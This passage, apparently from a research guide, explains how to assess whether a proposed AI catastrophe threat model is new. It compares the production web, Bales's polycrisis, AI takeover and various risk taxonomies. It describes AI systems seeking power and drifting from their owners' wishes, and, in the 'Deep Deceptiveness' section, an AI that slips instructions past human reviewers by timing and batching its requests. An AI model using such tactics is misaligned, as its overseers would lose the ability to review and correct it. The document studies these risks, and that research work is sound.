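| Going out with a whimper | AI pursues what is easy to measure | Gradual | Permanent disempowerment | Yes |
| Going out with a bang | Many AI systems seek influence | Slow build-up, sudden end | Permanent disempowerment | Yes |
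| Production web | Companies compete to produce faster | From about two years to much longer | Extinction | Disputed |
| Perfect storm | Many AI harms weaken society | Slow build-up, sudden end | Irreversible collapse | No |
| Failures between AI agents | Miscoordination, conflict or collusion | Varies | Depends on what the agents control | No |

### Would people with loyal AI see it coming?

When Critch published the production web, Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that its AI systems must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critics have since made the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

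One objection to the production web is that solving alignment would prevent the catastrophe, so the scenario would add little to the older argument. The companies' owners are dead by the end of the scenario, so an AI chief executive that truly served them would see the danger coming and tell the board. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it would to secure electricity for a factory. Governments would have loyal AI advisers too. A few powerful countries control most of the world's wealth and weapons, and they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If warned, their leaders would agree to stop because they don't want to die.

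Critch replies that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can wear it down. In his version, the AI chief executive consults the board regularly at first. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company relative to its rivals and tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that it will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board is better off dropping the meetings whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone kept them. The AI follows its instructions throughout, and the failure is in the bargaining between the boards.

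To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further and further from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about what the word means and partly about how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people, which Christiano thinks is very little. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the difference on human welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, that company's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the whole economy grows 10,000-fold. This leaves plenty of time to negotiate. It also weakens Bostrom's argument, at least as long as the law protects property.

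The calculation covers the cost of supporting people but not the loss from waiting for their approval, which might be much larger when rivals complete deals in seconds. Even so, a loyal AI could act quickly and still hand over the profits when its owners asked for them. Christiano's argument is stronger because Critch doesn't make clear why companies that ignore human welfare would beat companies that care about it and also invest heavily.

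The objection is less convincing when the AI is loyal but less competent than people think. Military leaders might see a system outperform them at many tasks and wrongly assume that it is also good at managing a nuclear crisis. The system could then recommend a disastrous policy by mistake. Christiano's side can answer that a system trusted with nuclear weapons should at least be able to forecast the risk of war, but the leaders may not find out that it can't until a crisis. The objection is also less convincing against Kasirzadeh's scenario. Much of the damage could come from crude systems before anyone has an adviser good enough to predict the result, and a public surrounded by deepfakes might not believe a warning.

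People can also understand a danger and still fail to stop it. Kosoy accepts that loyal AI systems with different owners could produce a result that is bad for all of them, though she thinks the systems could help design a way out. Nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another for decades, and each of their leaders knew that a war could kill them personally. Countries have found it much harder to cut greenhouse gas emissions, where the harm is slow and each country gains by leaving the effort to others. The early stages of the production web, when stopping would still be fairly easy, look more like climate change. The last stage resembles the nuclear case, but by then the factories are too well defended to shut down.

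## Writing a proposal down and finding its nearest predecessors

Christiano could argue with the production web in detail because Critch had told the story step by step. Many proposals are vaguer. An author might show that AI could weaken a country's institutions and then, a few pages later, describe a world in which humans have permanently lost control, with little explanation of how the first leads to the second. So an assessor writes the proposal down in a fixed form before searching for earlier versions. The form makes missing steps easy to see, and it is hard to search for a mechanism that nobody has identified.

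### What goes in the record

The record has seven fields. Here they are with the production web filled in:

1. *Assumptions about AI development.* Software becomes able to do nearly every job, and many competing companies can get it.
2. *Initiating cause* (what first goes wrong). Companies automate their management so as not to fall behind.
3. *Mechanism* (why the harm keeps growing). Competition rewards whoever produces and trades fastest.
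4. *Pathway* (the steps by which harm spreads). Automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, stop needing people, and use up farmland, water and oxygen.
5. *Safeguards that must fail.* Boards, regulators and competition law all fail to stop the companies in time.
6. *Endpoint.* Extinction.
7. *Why the endpoint is permanent.* Extinction needs no further argument. If people survived but were poor and dependent, this field would need one.

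Mechanism and pathway have separate fields because two stories can follow the same steps for different reasons. Factories might use up the oxygen because competition rewards it or because one misaligned system controls them all, and the two cases would require different preventive measures.

For the pathway and the safeguards, Sienicki and Sienicki offer what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. The assessor lists the transitions that lead from the start of the story to its end, and asks of each one what could enable it and what could block it. When the story runs through a disaster, the sequence goes roughly like this:

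AI-related hazard → real-world effects → spread on a large scale → failure to intervene → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failure to preserve or recover → existential outcome

Each of the six arrows needs its own argument. Good evidence that AI can help attack a power grid supports the first arrow, and perhaps the second, but it doesn't show whether people could repair the grid.

Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster, so it follows a different sequence. Authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful agency, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. A government that lets an AI system set interest rates has handed over some authority, but the sequence is far from complete if ministers can still replace the system.

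Sienicki and Sienicki name six barriers that might have to fail: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. Not every scenario involves all six. For example, if a terrorist's AI system works as intended, alignment hasn't failed. A completed record can show a gap in an argument, but it doesn't estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Engineers sometimes score each possible failure by how often it occurs and how easily they would detect it, but Sienicki and Sienicki don't attempt this.

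Writing a proposal down as a chain of events can miss feedback loops and background conditions such as a poor safety culture. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that older methods of analysing accidents miss these because they look for a single "root cause" that sets off a line of events. They think it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed. The assessor can do this by entering all the contributing causes in the record and describing any loops under the mechanism.

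Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a formula that helps to sort such factors:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), building far from towns (less exposure), or giving workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). A proposal that seems to describe a new hazard sometimes describes greater vulnerability to an old one.

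### Bales's polycrisis, field by field

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI could cause one bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. His paper is a good test of the record because it contains more than one threat model even though its structure is unusually explicit.

The assumptions field lists Bales's three conditions: no dominant actor, a pace of change that people can keep up with, and no insatiable AI agents. The first condition is weak, since Bales counts even the years of American dominance after the Cold War as multipolar because other countries could still check what the United States did. The third still allows AI agents that work as military drones or chief executives. Bales also assumes that AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy, the military and scientific research.

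He then makes three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The distinctions between kinds have to be useful ones, because counting disinformation on different days as different kinds of harm would lengthen the list without adding anything to it. These harms can be serious and still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. One of Bales's examples, the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million.

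INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main reason is that some of them weaken society's capacity to deal with the others, in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Responding to one emergency after another uses up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
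- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

In a made-up example, a government can handle ten serious incidents a month. Cyberattacks alone would cause eight and disinformation alone would cause six, so it could cope with either. Together they would cause 14, leaving four unanswered. If the cyberattacks also disabled some of the offices that respond, reducing the government's capacity to seven, then seven incidents would go unanswered.

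Harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to understand the scenarios in which things go badly. That is reasonable, but the record should also include the assumption that the harmful interactions outweigh the helpful ones.

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three routes, and they need separate entries because they differ in nearly every field.

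| Field | Extreme power concentration | Systemic control loss | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A few people, companies or countries have the best AI | Groups hand decisions to AI so as not to fall behind | AI systems seek power |
| Pathway | They gain wealth, surveillance and automated armies, and use these to gain more | AI comes to make most of the decisions that shape society | AI systems use the power they already have to seize the rest |
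| Safeguards that fail | Institutions too weak to break up monopolies or restrain rulers | Elites who benefit, rivals who won't stop, people who have lost the skills to intervene | A society too divided to notice the danger and respond |
| Endpoint | Dictators, monopolies or a few superpowers control nearly everything | Nobody steers civilisation | Extinction, or a world that is bad for humans |
| Why permanent | Elites use their power to keep it | The obstacles to intervening persist | People are dead or unable to resist |
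| Nearest earlier arguments | AI-enabled coups and lasting totalitarianism | "Going out with a whimper" and the production web | Misaligned AI that seeks power |

The takeover route applies the ordinary takeover argument to conditions that make takeover easier. Bales gives two reasons why a polycrisis would help a power-seeking AI. First, powerful people may already have given their AI systems a great deal of control, so the systems would need less ability to seize the rest. An attempt would also be less risky, so even a system with only a moderate desire for power might try. Second, a weakened society is worse at recognising the danger and agreeing on a response. He says these points support the existing arguments but are not an "independent argument for takeover".

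In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, a polycrisis increases society's vulnerability but leaves the hazard unchanged. If a power-seeking AI had a 2 percent chance of success against a healthy society and a 10 percent chance during a polycrisis, the polycrisis would make the AI five times as likely to succeed, but it would not explain why the AI sought power.

Bales says his assumptions describe how the story begins and don't limit where it can go. This is how he explains including this route, which may look inconsistent with the assumption that nobody builds insatiable agents, and extreme power concentration, which seems to contradict the assumption that power stays divided. The assessor should therefore note when each assumption stops holding. Otherwise a reader could think that all three of Bales's routes to catastrophe avoid takeover, when only two do.

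In Bales's account, power could become concentrated without anyone plotting a coup, just because some people have better AI than others. His account of control loss includes AI systems pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want, as in Christiano's "whimper". He adds that even if every system were aligned with its owner's narrow interests, competition among the owners could leave most people, or everyone, worse off.

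The permanence field is the weakest for both. Bales says concentrated power might persist "for a long time", which is not the same as permanently, and that loss of control would be existential if it persisted. He gives some reasons to think both could last, but calls all three pathways speculative.

### A profile in seven dimensions

Once the fields are complete, a short description makes it easier to compare proposals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions. The third column below gives Chin's own coding of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The last column applies the scheme to Bales's polycrisis.

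| Dimension | Options | Weapons attack | Polycrisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional | Both |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Succeeds | Both |
| Entity | Humans, AI or a combination | Humans | Combination |
| Polarity | One agent or several | One | Several |
| Linearity | A direct chain, or feedback and cascades | Direct chain | Feedback and cascades |
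| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved, or to outsiders too | Those involved | Outsiders too |
| Order | Direct effects, or effects of those effects | Direct | Effects of effects |

The two profiles have almost nothing in common, so the weapons literature alone would be a poor place to look for predecessors of the polycrisis. The scheme is less useful when profiles match, because threats with similar profiles can work quite differently. For example, a terrorist who uses AI to shut down hospitals would have much the same profile as one who uses it to make a virus.

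People may also disagree about the coding. Chin classifies the reach of a weapons attack as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. But most victims of an engineered virus would have had nothing to do with making it, so there is a good case for the opposite classification. An assessor should write down the reason for each choice rather than rely on the label.

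Chin also breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, these are a model with the relevant capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. This breakdown is useful but stops too early for our purposes, because Chin's subject is catastrophic risk, which can mean several million deaths, and existential risk is only a part of that. The fields for the endpoint and its permanence have to come from other sources.

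### Searching for the mechanism

The search should begin with a plain sentence that states the proposal without its setting or vocabulary. For Bales's second route, that sentence might be "People hand decisions to AI because those who refuse fall behind, and later they can't take the decisions back." Closely related ideas are called "going out with a whimper", the "production web", "enfeeblement" and "loss of human agency and autonomy", so someone who searched only for "systemic control loss" could miss all of them.

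It is also a mistake to assume that two proposals match because they use the same term. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI risk repository* that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Psychologists call this mistake the jingle fallacy, and they call the opposite mistake, treating one thing as two because it has two names, the jangle fallacy. Titles are therefore poor evidence of either a match or novelty.

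Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository to reduce this confusion. It is the largest collection of its kind, with 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, and it classifies them in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these categories also has an "other" option. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as competitive dynamics and AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones.

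The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains how to use the database, which links each risk to its source with quotations and page numbers. An assessor looking for predecessors of systemic control loss could start with the subdomain on loss of human agency, then try those on competitive dynamics, power centralisation and multi-agent risks. Checking several helps because Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in the subdomain that fits best, even when it fits others. Another 219 entries have no subdomain, because the description either lacked detail or didn't meet their definition of a risk. Subdomain filters will miss those entries, so the assessor should also search the text.

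The repository's most important limitation is its selection of sources. It was meant to cover broad frameworks, so it excludes documents about only one category of risk, along with book chapters, theses and anything not in English. This rules out much of the work that develops a single threat model in detail, which is where the nearest predecessor is likely to be. The repository also doesn't record how risks interact, so a searcher could find every one of Bales's harms in it without learning whether anyone had combined them.

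It also goes out of date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes growth from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. In August 2026 the initiative still listed the December version as the latest, so newer proposals need a separate search.

The assessor can start with the repository, then follow references back to earlier work, look for later work that cites the same sources, and search the forums where much of the baseline first appeared. The proposal's own bibliography is often the quickest way to find its predecessors. Bales, for example, cites Christiano, Critch and Russell, Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in his discussion of loss of control, and notes elsewhere that Kasirzadeh has a related threat model with a different framing and evidence.

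An assessor can also test a search before trusting it. When Slattery and colleagues screened thousands of records with the help of machine learning, they checked whether four papers they already knew to be relevant would turn up. Three did, but the fourth was several thousand records further down the queue, at a point where other signs suggested it was safe to stop. After they switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. An assessor can do the same on a small scale by checking whether a search about loss of control finds Christiano's post, and changing the search terms if it doesn't.

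### Lists that lead beyond takeover

Comparing a proposal only with takeover by misaligned AI, the best-known threat model, can miss closer predecessors. Bales's paper would easily pass as new if it were compared only with Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI. Bales describes the polycrisis as largely distinct from the power-seeking threat model, and he is right about two of his routes. But the first of those routes resembles earlier work on totalitarianism, and the second resembles the production web.

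AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a table that lines up similar claims made under different names, which makes it very useful for recognising a restated misalignment argument. It covers 14 sources, from Omohundro's paper on AI drives to work from 2023, and most of them are about misaligned AI. AI Impacts warns that the table isn't comprehensive and that matching entries are closely related, not identical. Some entries are steps in an argument, while others are items from a list of problems. An assessor can use a match to decide what to read next.

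Broader lists help correct the bias. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has four categories, which Chin lists as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Only the last is about takeover. A single scenario can also span several categories. A company racing its rivals might cut back on testing, overlook a fault because its safety team is too small, and release a system that seeks power. That scenario involves three of the four categories, so it is worth checking the others even after finding the proposal in one.

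Hendrycks and Mazeika give a more detailed list of eight hazards: weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics (people becoming less able to reason well and find out what is true), proxy misspecification, value lock-in, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking. The descriptions are short, but the list dates from 2022 and includes ideas that later authors developed at much greater length. Enfeeblement, for example, means people hand so many important functions to machines that humanity loses the ability to govern itself.

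The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of existing research, is a good place to check whether the early steps of a proposal have any evidence behind them. Bales cites the 2025 edition for evidence about cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and accidents. Because the report is a synthesis, it is less suited to tracing who first had an idea.

*TASRA*, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, approaches the matter through accountability. Its decision tree sorts harms to society into six types with a series of questions about whoever created the AI:

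1. Is there a unified group mainly accountable for it? If not, the harm comes from *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the group expect a major impact? If not, the result was *bigger than expected*, as when something leaks from a laboratory.
3. Did it expect a substantial risk of harm? If not, the result was *worse than expected*.
4. Did it intend harm? If not, this is *willful indifference*.
5. Was it acting for a state? If not, this is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, *state weaponization*.

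The first type is the most useful for widening a search. Critch and Russell's real example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had no category for such cases in his earlier taxonomy because he assumed that a system's creators share one intention.

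However, the tree sorts stories by who is responsible, so stories with the same mechanism, and therefore the same threat model, can fall into different categories. Suppose a misaligned AI seizes power. If it escaped from a small experiment, the harm was bigger than expected. If its developers had confidently released it as a product, the harm was worse than expected. If they knew the danger and carried on, they were willfully indifferent.

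The tree is also exhaustive. Every possible proposal fits somewhere in it, so finding a place for one doesn't show that anyone has thought of it before. Critch and Russell make the related point that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, using a joke example that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

### What an empty cell means

Taxonomies can also reveal possible gaps in the literature. In 2022 DeepMind's safety team arranged published threat models in a grid. The columns gave the technical cause (specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both), and the rows gave the path to catastrophe (misaligned power-seeking or the interaction of multiple systems). The team placed Cohen and colleagues' argument about an agent that seizes control of its reward under specification gaming and power-seeking. It placed five others, including Carlsmith's, under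 both causes and power-seeking. It put question marks in the two cells where goal misgeneralization, alone or with specification gaming, leads to catastrophe through the interaction of multiple systems.

DeepMind's team called these potential gaps in the literature and said it would be interesting to see someone fill them. Candidates are easy to invent. For example, scheduling systems for ports, railways and warehouses could be trained in years of plenty, when short queues mean that goods are moving, and learn to keep queues short. In a drought, they could then do so by turning food shipments away. Each refusal would send more cargo to the next system, which would refuse it too, and cities that depend on these systems would run out of food.

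This would fill a cell, but the grid's headings already include both the cause and the path. The scenario might still be useful, particularly if the interaction produced a danger that the separate parts did not. But the story so far doesn't explain why humanity could never recover, and the grid has no row or column that would reveal the omission.

An empty cell might mean that nobody has described the combination, that the reviewers missed a description of it, or that the combination makes too little difference for anyone to have written about it. The second explanation is plausible here, since DeepMind's team said that it hadn't analysed the multiple-systems case much and that such scenarios can have other technical causes. The team also concentrated on popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, and coups and engineered pandemics have no cell.

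Even the filled cells are uncertain, because an argument could fit more than one column. When one of the grid's authors later considered adding Soares's argument about honesty, the author would probably have put it under specification gaming but thought it could also be goal misgeneralization. A gap in one column is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is new.

Larger schemes produce far more gaps. Chin's seven dimensions have three options for entity and two for each of the others, which allows 3 × 2⁶ = 192 profiles, but Chin applies them to six risks. Most of the remaining profiles are empty because nobody has tried to fill them, and many may not correspond to any plausible story.

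A taxonomy can omit a threat that researchers have already described. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) reports that the domain taxonomy had 23 subdomains in December 2024. It now has 24, because multi-agent risks were added. Slattery and colleagues found the topic in only 7 percent of the frameworks they reviewed, or about five out of 74. Christiano had published his post more than five years before December 2024, and Critch had described the production web in 2021, but someone who consulted the taxonomy that month might have concluded that catastrophe through many interacting AI systems was a new idea.

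The subject was neglected, as the Cooperative AI Foundation observed in *New Report*, but some work on it already existed. The neglect is a good reason to do more, but it doesn't justify crediting the next author with discovering the subject.

A search that finds no predecessor is evidence only about the places it covered, so the assessor should record which collections, bibliographies and forums they searched, with what wording and on what date. If the search finds a predecessor, the assessor should note in the entry which fields match and which don't. Bales's takeover route matches the misalignment argument in cause, pathway and endpoint but differs in the safeguards. His power concentration route has the same endpoint as the argument about lasting totalitarianism but a different cause, because nobody has to plan it.

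## Tests that separate a new failure category from a restatement

Few proposals match an earlier threat model in every field of the record, so an assessor has to decide which differences matter. Researchers have no agreed standard for this. Tom Davidson uses three conditions specifically to assess gradual disempowerment. OpenAI wants the risks it tracks to be "net new", but it uses the term for harms that people couldn't already cause without advanced AI, whether or not anyone has described them before.

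Without a standard, an assessor can use five tests. Three come from arguments about particular threat models: removing the known causes, supposing the known remedies worked, and checking whether the conditions in the scenario could last without turning into a known case. The other two, comparing the harm and comparing the early evidence, are adapted from engineering, incident reporting and psychology. The accuracy of all five is hard to check because there is no set of threat models with agreed classifications.

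### What other fields count as one failure

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers distinguish the way something fails (the failure mode) from the failure's cause and effect. If a pump stops delivering water, the cause might be a worn bearing, a power cut or a blocked pipe. The effect might be a flooded basement or an overheated reactor, depending on what the pump was for. The engineers would record one failure mode with several possible causes.

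Engineers distinguish a failure's mode, cause and effect, which correspond roughly to the pathway, cause and endpoint of a threat model. But the labels depend on where the analysis starts. Someone studying a pump would call a worn bearing a cause, while someone studying bearings would call it a failure mode. Similarly, goal misgeneralization is a result for someone studying how training works and a cause for someone studying AI takeover. Two assessors who start at different levels could therefore agree about everything that happens in a proposed threat model but disagree about whether its cause is new.

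Software security has more explicit rules. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns identifiers to publicly known software flaws so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws should normally get separate identifiers if each can be fixed independently, but they count as one if they depend on each other. For example, if a program writes past the end of its allotted memory only when a number grows too large for the space that stores it, the two errors count as one vulnerability.

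MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older document, treats two flaws as separate if the vendor could fix one without fixing the other, whether or not it does. For example, six independent flaws that a company repairs in a single update still count as six.

One flaw can also affect many products. Products that contain the same faulty code share an identifier. Products that rely on the same outside component share a flaw only if there is no secure way to use that component. Otherwise, each product that uses it insecurely has a flaw of its own.

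The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, had a similar counting problem. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that might misidentify many people. Editors would soon be overwhelmed if they had to investigate every misidentification as a new incident. The paper therefore defines a *variant* as an incident that shares a known incident's causes, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. Under this definition, every misidentification after the first would be a variant.

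*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes variants more loosely, as events with similar causes, harms and system characteristics. This looser definition suits threat models better. "Infrastructure capture", the invented story about AI systems that lock human crews out of the water supply, has the same kind of cause as the chess robot argument and a similar outcome, but it wouldn't be a variant under the strict definition because it involves a different system.

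Incident editors also face uncertainty that threat modelers mostly avoid. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and finds that uncertainty is unavoidable, including about what caused the harm. A threat modeler can stipulate the cause, and if a proposal leaves it unclear, the assessor can ask.

The jangle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. The psychologist Truman Kelley named it in 1927, using the example of intelligence tests and school achievement tests, which he thought measured mostly the same thing. Psychologists can check for it by giving both tests to the same people. If the scores rise and fall together and predict the same outcomes, the two names probably refer to one trait. The opposite mistake, using one name for different things, also occurs with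 threat models. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that the name "gradual disempowerment" is used for several different threat models.

### Taking away causes and supposing remedies

In the removal test, the assessor removes a known cause from the story and checks whether the story still ends in catastrophe. If it doesn't, the story probably belongs with the argument that already covers that cause. Christiano objects to the production web on these grounds, arguing that without misaligned AI, loyal AI advisers would warn the owners in time. The argument about AI-enabled coups passes the same test easily, because an obedient AI army would help the plotters.

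The AI Incident Database uses a version of this test by excluding events that would have happened without the AI. It can be hard to judge whether an event would have happened anyway. McGregor and colleagues note that Palestinians might object to facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints while also arguing that the people who operate the checkpoints would still impose harms without it.

The removal test can mislead when one cause can substitute for another. DeepMind's safety team noted that the five threat models it had placed under both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization would still hold if one of the two were absent. Someone who removed only specification gaming would find that the threat model still held and might think they had found a new category. So the test requires removing the known causes one at a time and then all together.

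The result also depends on how misalignment is defined. Removing misalignment stops the production web scenario if its AI chief executives count as misaligned, as Christiano thinks, but the scenario still happens if they don't, as Critch thinks. Others can check an assessor's result only if the assessor says which definition they used.

In the remedy test, the assessor asks whether the risk would remain if the known remedies worked fully. The answer matters because people use threat models to decide what to work on. If existing research would eliminate a danger as a side effect, that danger may not need its own research programme.

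The two tests usually agree, because many remedies work by removing the cause. They can disagree when a remedy acts after the cause has taken effect. For example, suppose outside inspectors could reliably detect any hidden goal in an AI system. They would catch both a system that had learned to seek power and one that a company's executives had secretly made loyal to themselves. Misalignment and secret loyalties would still be different threats, because better training feedback might prevent the accidental goal but would not stop executives who were determined to plant one.

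Following MITRE's clarification, the assessor should look for a remedy that would stop one danger but not the other, even if people would in practice use a remedy that stops both. A permanent worldwide halt to AI development would prevent every threat in the baseline, but that does not make them all one threat model.

A remedy also has to be defined narrowly enough that some risks could remain even if it works. If "solving alignment" means building AI that foresees and prevents every bad outcome, no risk could remain. "The system tries to do what its operators want" is a better definition, because a system could meet it and still contribute to a disaster.

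### The harm, the early evidence and what lasts

The third test is whether the proposed threat model differs from its nearest predecessor in its endpoint or in the people harmed. A difference can change who needs protection and who has a reason to help. For instance, some powerful people may expect to benefit if a dictator would keep control, but almost nobody benefits from extinction.

Comparing harms is a weak test on its own. Misaligned AI and a human coup can both end in permanent disempowerment, although their causes are different. Conversely, a faulty electrical grid might cut off town A in one storm and town B in another, but engineers would treat this as one failure with two possible effects. A difference in harm counts for more when something else in the threat model explains it.

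The fourth test is whether the proposal predicts different early evidence from existing threat models. If two threat models predict the same warning signs in the same circumstances, they may be one threat model with two names. If the predicted signs differ, researchers can at least find out which model is closer to the truth. Psychologists use a similar check for the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

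The main difficulty is that some dangers involve concealment. A deceptively aligned system and a system with a secret loyalty would both behave well in ordinary tests, but they would still be different threats because the secretly loyal one has a human conspirator behind it. The assessor therefore needs to consider evidence beyond the system's behaviour, such as who had access to the training data and whether anyone altered it.

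The fifth test is whether the conditions the proposal needs could persist without turning into a known case. It comes from disputes like the one over Christiano's "whimper", in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Critics have argued that dependence on AI would make AI hard to get rid of, but wouldn't make its goals hard to fix. YouTube's recommendation system once aimed at clicks, and the company changed that goal without abandoning recommendations. For the scenario to last, something has to permanently prevent similar corrections. If AI systems prevent them in order to keep their power, the proposal restates the familiar threat of misaligned AI seeking power.

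The takeover route in Bales's polycrisis fails this test because it requires an AI that seeks power. His systemic loss-of-control route could pass if rivalry between groups prevented each group from ever taking decisions back from AI.

An assessor can apply this test too strictly. Permanent disempowerment always ends with humans lacking control, so all stories about it eventually resemble each other. The assessor should check whether the known case is needed to reach the catastrophe or happens only afterwards. If an AI system seized formal power after humanity had already lost its last realistic chance of recovery, the seizure wouldn't make the earlier steps a restatement.

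### A scale of results

"New" and "not new" are too crude for most proposals. The scale below has five results.

| Result | What differs from the baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New category | The story reaches catastrophe without any known cause, and the known remedies would not prevent it | AI-enabled coups, if the baseline contained only misaligned AI |
| New pathway within a known category | The cause is known, but the harm spreads by different steps that call for different safeguards | "Deep Deceptiveness", described below |
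| New cause of a known pathway | Something different sets off familiar steps | Bales's power concentration, which needs no plot |
| New evidence | The story is the same, but we have more reason to believe or doubt it | Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open |
| New name | Only the vocabulary or setting differs | "Infrastructure capture" |

A proposal can receive more than one of these results. Bales's paper, for example, needs a separate result for each of its three routes. A new category isn't necessarily more valuable than new evidence. An experiment that raised the estimated probability of an old danger from 1 percent to 10 percent would usually matter more than identifying a new danger with a probability of one in a million.

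When the tests disagree, the removal and remedy tests should count most, since they concern what produces the catastrophe and what would prevent it. Some cases will still be unclear. The CVE Program assigns one identifier to two flaws by default when it is unclear whether they can be fixed independently, and allows entries to be split or merged later. An assessor can similarly file a doubtful proposal under its nearest predecessor, with a note explaining the doubt, and move it if someone finds a remedy that works on only one of the two.

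### A disputed case: "Deep Deceptiveness"

Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* describes a class of problem that he thought went "largely unrecognized" and that he hadn't seen in the plans of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. It argues against the hope that developers could make AI safe by training it not to deceive people.

He imagines an AI whose training has left it with internal mechanisms that shut down deceptive thoughts. The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a human-run laboratory. It notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays. Human operators cause these delays by reviewing the instructions, but the AI's training blocks it from thinking about how to avoid the review.

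The AI notices that its thinking keeps stalling and treats this as an ordinary obstacle. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, a format it uses for strategy games, and searches for a solution there. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after about a dozen smaller ones. In the real world, this gets the instructions past the reviewers. No single step looked deceptive, and each used a skill the AI needs for legitimate work.

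Soares calls the details unlikely. He claims more generally that if deceiving people would help an AI achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find some way to exploit it.

Other researchers thought the problem was more familiar. Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center interpreted it as an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem his organisation already had in mind. Soares replied that the AI might understand its own reasoning and not care about reporting it. The DeepMind author who leaned towards classifying the argument as specification gaming, with power-seeking as the path, assumed that human feedback can't reliably separate deceptive from honest behaviour, even when the feedback covers the AI's reasoning.

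The removal test supports DeepMind's placement. One of the two solutions Soares describes is to build an AI whose goals really wouldn't benefit from deceiving its operators. This removes the conflict between the AI's goals and the operators' wishes, and the danger disappears with it.

The result of the remedy test depends on how we describe the remedy. If we describe it as "penalise every deceptive thought that the detectors recognise", it could work as designed and the danger would remain, whereas "make the AI honest" removes the danger by definition. The narrower description is fairer because it matches what Soares says researchers at major laboratories were proposing.

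The early evidence is partly different too. Soares expects that training against deception will seem to work on weak systems and then fail as they learn more abstract ways of thinking. A system with ordinary deceptive alignment would also behave well at first. But an inspector who could read a system's thoughts would find a plan to deceive people in the deceptively aligned system, and might find nothing suspicious in the one Soares describes.

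The story has no new endpoint and involves misalignment from the start, so the best result is "new pathway within a known category." Soares and the DeepMind author can both be right, because the cause is old but a detector that only looks for deceptive thoughts would miss the new steps.

### A worked example: advisers with the same flaw

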